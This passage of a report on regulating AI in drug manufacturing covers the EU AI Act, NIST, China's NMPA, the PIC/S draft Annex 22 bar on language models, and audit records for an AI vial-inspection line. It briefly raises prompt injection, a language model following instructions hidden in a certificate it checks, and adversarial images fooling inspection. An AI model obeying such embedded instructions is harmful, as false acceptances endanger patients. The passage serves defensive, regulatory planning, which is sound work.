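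Article 15 is the strictest text on attacks, but it probably doesn't apply to the vial line. The Act doesn't list the inspection of medicines as a high-risk use, and medicines law isn't among the product laws it refers to. A model that looks for cancer in hospital scans is much more likely to be covered. The annex written for lines like the vial line hardly mentions attacks.

### NIST and China's device regulator

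NIST's classification of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the most useful of these texts for planning an attack test. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, so a factory can use it to check whether its testers have left out any kinds of attack.

In August 2025, NIST also proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to five kinds of AI use, including predictive models like the one on the vial line. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft that applies its widely used cybersecurity framework to AI. Both documents can help a factory look for missing controls, but they don't replace the rules for medicines.

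China's guideline for AI medical devices comes closer to requiring an attack test. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, summarise it as a checklist of documents for a manufacturer's application. One entry is a report of stress and adversarial tests "if applicable", which gives manufacturers a lot of discretion. Liu and Yu compared the checklist with the public summary for an approved breast ultrasound system and reported tests of accuracy, repeatability and speed but no adversarial test, though the full application may have contained one.

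### The proposed bar on language models

The PIC/S draft Annex 22 would exclude language models from critical uses because the same input can produce different outputs. This could affect the factory's certificate grader, whose use looks critical if its "accept" alone lets glass into production. The factory might argue that the impact is only indirect if every finished vial is inspected later.

ISPE (2025), an engineering society for the drug industry, criticised this line in its comments on the draft. It objected that PIC/S doesn't define "direct impact" and that dividing uses only into critical and non-critical ignores degrees of risk. ISPE would allow language models in critical uses when a manufacturer can justify them with a risk assessment, and it argued that barring them would hold back innovation.

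Drapeau explains why language models have difficulty meeting the draft's other requirements. A factory can't prove that its test documents were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its verdict may be plausible without describing how the model reached it. The model can also be confident and wrong, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person will miss some errors. And a vendor that runs the model on its own servers may change it without the factory noticing. This last problem also matters for security, because the factory can't check the hash of a model file it doesn't have.

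Variable output is a weaker reason because, as Drapeau notes, drug makers already rely on people and biological tests that vary. He proposes instead that drug makers qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and repeat the assessment when any of these changes. He compares this with their practice runs for sterile filling, which test the staff and equipment together.

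Repeatability doesn't protect against attack either. The vial model always gives the same verdict on the same picture, so a picture that misleads it once will mislead it every time. The better security argument for the bar, which PIC/S doesn't use, is that a language model may follow instructions in the document it is checking, and the author often wants the document to pass.

Supporters of a more flexible rule usually offer human review as the safeguard. In the draft, PIC/S accepts less testing of a model that only advises a person, if the manufacturer monitors that person's training and performance. Pharmaceutical Online describes a case in which human review failed. A company used AI to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and quality staff approved each rating. The model had been trained on data from a sterile production site, and it rated every problem at a packaging site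 low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked reasonable by itself, and the pattern appeared only when somebody compared several months of ratings.

Nobody attacked that system, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness by keeping each false verdict plausible. A company that relies on reviewers should therefore test them with known errors, as Drapeau suggests, and look for patterns across many verdicts.

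EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, and industry groups asked it to permit language models in critical uses within a strong risk-based framework. In O'Connell's (2026) interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafters would consider judging a model by its impact on patients and products instead of by whether its output varies.

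EMA took up that question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. It asked the experts whether safeguards could reliably contain wrong or invented output, what should happen when a safeguard fails, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards. The workshop suggests that the drafters were open to a change, but EMA hadn't announced one by early November.

Current evidence supports not letting a language model make a critical decision alone, especially when the party being checked wrote the document. But there isn't enough evidence to treat every model with repeatable output as safe. A better rule would be based on who controls the input, how much harm a false "accept" could do, and whether an independent measurement would reveal the error.

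### Records for an inspector

The records must let an inspector who arrives two years after the tests start from one accepted vial and find out which model judged it, who approved that model and what evidence the approver had. A record is more convincing if it was made at the time and the person under scrutiny couldn't change it afterwards.

In Annex 22, PIC/S would have manufacturers keep the actual test data and, where relevant, the physical objects used in the test. ISPE wanted less detail in this clause because practice is changing quickly. Keeping the objects is worthwhile on the vial line, since a cracked vial in a cupboard can prove that somebody altered its picture or its label. The factory should be able to produce:

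- the description of the model's intended use, including inputs that somebody might craft, with the date of approval
- the threat model, and the name of the person who accepted each risk that the factory left without a control
- the origin of every training picture and pretrained model, and the results of the independent relabelling
- the test set, its signed hash, the log of who opened it, a count of how often the factory used it, and the vials themselves
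- the approved test plan and the score for each picture, so that the inspector can recalculate the 98.5%
- the measured catch rate of the human inspectors whom the model replaced
- the attack-test plan, every attempt including the failures, the results beside ordinary performance, and a list of attacks that nobody tried
- the signed release file for each version, with the reason for every change, both approvers, and any decision not to retest
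- a list of everyone with access, including the vendor's staff, and the dates when a manager last checked it
- the audit trail, the copies of its hashes held elsewhere, and notes of what reviewers questioned
- the results of seeded checks and drift monitoring, with the action staff took after each alarm
- the training records of people who review the model's verdicts, and how many planted errors they found
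- contracts that require the vendor to report security incidents and model changes
- for each suspected attack, the last trusted record, the vials the factory re-examined, and the reasons for each decision to recall them or let them stand
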